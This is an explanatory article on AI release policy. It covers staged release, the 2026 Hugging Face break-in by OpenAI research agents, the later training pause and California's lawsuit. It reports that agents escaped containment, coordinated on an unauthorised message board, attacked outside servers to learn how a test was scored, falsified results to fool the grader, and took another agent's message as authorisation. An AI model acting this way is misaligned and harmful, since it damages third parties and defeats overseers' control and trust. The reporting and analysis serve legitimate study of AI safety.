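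Refusing to publish weights would not keep dangerous abilities scarce for long if others publish theirs. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match the hacking ability of the models involved in the July break-in. This gives defenders a reason to want strong models early. Pachocki considers defence against such attacks the best reason to keep developing far more capable models at speed.

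### Releasing in stages

Staged release is a compromise in which a developer gives a model to a small group and expands access if nothing serious goes wrong. OpenAI's statement mentions several versions, including restricting a model to trusted users and releasing the tools an AI system developed but not the system itself. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first.

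An invented example shows what a company can gain. Suppose a model will handle 10 million sessions a day at full release and has a harmful fault that appears in one session in 100,000. The company recognises the fault after ten cases and then needs three days to withdraw the model.

| Share of use in the first stage | Time until ten cases | Total cases before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 310 |
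| 10% | 1 day | 40 |
| 1% | 10 days | 13 |
| 0.1% | 100 days | About 10 |

A first stage covering 1% of use prevents about 96% of the harm and takes ten days. Reducing it to 0.1% would prevent hardly any more harm and would lengthen the stage to over three months. The best size depends on how common the fault is, which the company doesn't know in advance. If the fault were a hundred times rarer, a 1% stage would need almost three years to produce ten cases.

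The calculation also assumes that early users resemble later ones. Selected partners are often security specialists or large businesses, and a company can learn little from their work about how a model responds to a lonely teenager. A random sample of ordinary users would be more informative, but a company would probably not want to give them a model with dangerous abilities.

Limited access disadvantages the people left out. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking tools would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

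Staged release gives critics some of the delay they want and developers evidence from real use. It helps with misalignment only if the company is willing to stop between stages. OpenAI did not stop after its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it knew the model tended to exceed its authority.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A model can do damage before staged release begins, which is when the first outside user gets access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May and June 2026 the company began training several research models that it did not intend to release. During training, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They did so again in July, and went much further, during tests of hacking ability.

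| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and resumed its tests; agents set up a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
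| July 13–19 | Agents attack OpenAI's internal networks and gain full control of a research cluster |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation; OpenAI links its agents to the attack and discloses its role |

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control misaligned AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once it was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly took part.

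OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a software flaw to obtain a secret code. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Many of the agents involved had impossible tasks.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents wanted answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, however, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes, but believed the scoring software would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

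Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. One hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. Others refused, including one that reasoned the activity was "clearly unethical" and left the board alone.

This was misalignment, since OpenAI had asked for none of it. It looks more like large-scale reward hacking than a plan to harm people or seize power. That is only partly reassuring, because an attack does its victims much the same damage either way.

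The known damage was limited. The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported that its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected, and OpenAI said the same of its own customers' data and services.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was narrow. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's networks, and they did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the Wijk report, but they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

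### The pause in training

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible and stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It restored these activities one by one under stricter security. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI ran smaller experiments to look for misalignment. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence of Astra's hacking ability, and says the slowdown caused great cost and delay.

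Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. It said that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The article quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, who argued that people would need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge. It notes that Anthropic and Meta had also reported models escaping their sandboxes in internal tests.

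### Is release still the important barrier?

In a post quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research concluded from such incidents that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." On this view, a capable misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests, so outside testers should start during training.

METR had made much of this argument in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before release suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the buyer. METR compared powerful AI instead with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require precautions in the laboratory. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue its own goals while working inside the company. METR added that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw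 a model from customers, but somebody can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

METR later tried to assess the danger inside real companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises the conclusion that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge. The July attack came fairly close to this. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but for days nobody there understood what hundreds of them were doing.

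Release can make a model safer in one respect, because companies often put more safeguards on their products than on their experiments. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards in its hacking tests to find out what the models could do, and it had not applied its chain-of-thought monitoring to the tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved the monitoring with the incident in mind.

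A longer wait before launch could therefore increase the danger if the model spends that time in poorly protected tests. A law that added 30 days of testing but set no rules for containing the models would keep each one for another month in the setting where this attack began. OpenAI's governance framework has a similar gap, because it covers released models but covers internal use only "in some cases".

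Hobbhahn's claim is still too strong as a general rule. It holds for agents that can attack computer networks, since they need an internet connection rather than customers, but not for faults that do harm through conversation. GPT-4o's flattery could do little harm inside OpenAI's offices, but became dangerous when the company released the model to hundreds of millions of people. Release is also when a company loses control over who uses a model and for what. Even METR considers testing before release probably necessary, though not sufficient.

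### Haste before release

The Hugging Face attack counts strongly against the claim that release dates are the main danger. It counts less against the claim that haste is the main danger, because a company in a hurry can also cut short the checks it makes before it continues training, starts a risky test or gives a model to its staff. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use is an example.

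OpenAI made a similar decision when it resumed hacking tests about three days after opening the July 5 security incident. By its own account, it had not yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containment and alignment. An internal team had noticed both in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant these findings were. After the attack, OpenAI took weeks to make its research systems safer. That work might well have prevented the break-in if OpenAI had done it in early July.

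Time alone would not have been enough, because the warning also had to reach someone with the authority to keep the tests closed. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI does not say in its account that competition influenced the decision to resume. The fast restart and missed warning are consistent with haste, but also with ordinary poor communication.

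The incentive to hurry may be even stronger for a model's internal use than for its public release. Apollo Research points out that a developer can extend its lead by using its best model to automate the work of skilled AI researchers, its scarcest resource. Customers don't see this internal use, so they can't penalize the developer for carelessness. Pachocki, whose company is trying to automate its research, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on shared safety standards.

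Writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents in July left an unusually clear record because they discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and messages. But in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators found small falsifications that the agents had made to fool the scoring software. If later models leave less evidence, companies will learn less from each incident, however long they pause afterwards.

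### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

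The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the investigation. According to Xinhua, the state says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in tests more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. It is hard to judge severity from the count alone, since a loss of control could be anything from a stray internet connection to an incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The complaint describes further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government health databases.

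California and OpenAI appear to disagree about who discovered the attack. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI said in its August report that its own security alert revealed the attack on July 19 and that it then notified Hugging Face. In both accounts, the agents had already been active for more than a week.

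OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said that the company takes misalignment seriously (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Similar incidents elsewhere suggest that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they don't show that its precautions were adequate, because its competitors may have been careless too.

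California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but these would probably matter less than the orders. If the court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways.

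The case could also produce better evidence about haste than any published so far. If it goes ahead, California can demand internal documents and question employees under oath about why OpenAI resumed its tests on July 8, whether anyone asked for more time, and whether a competitor's plans or a launch date came up in the decision.
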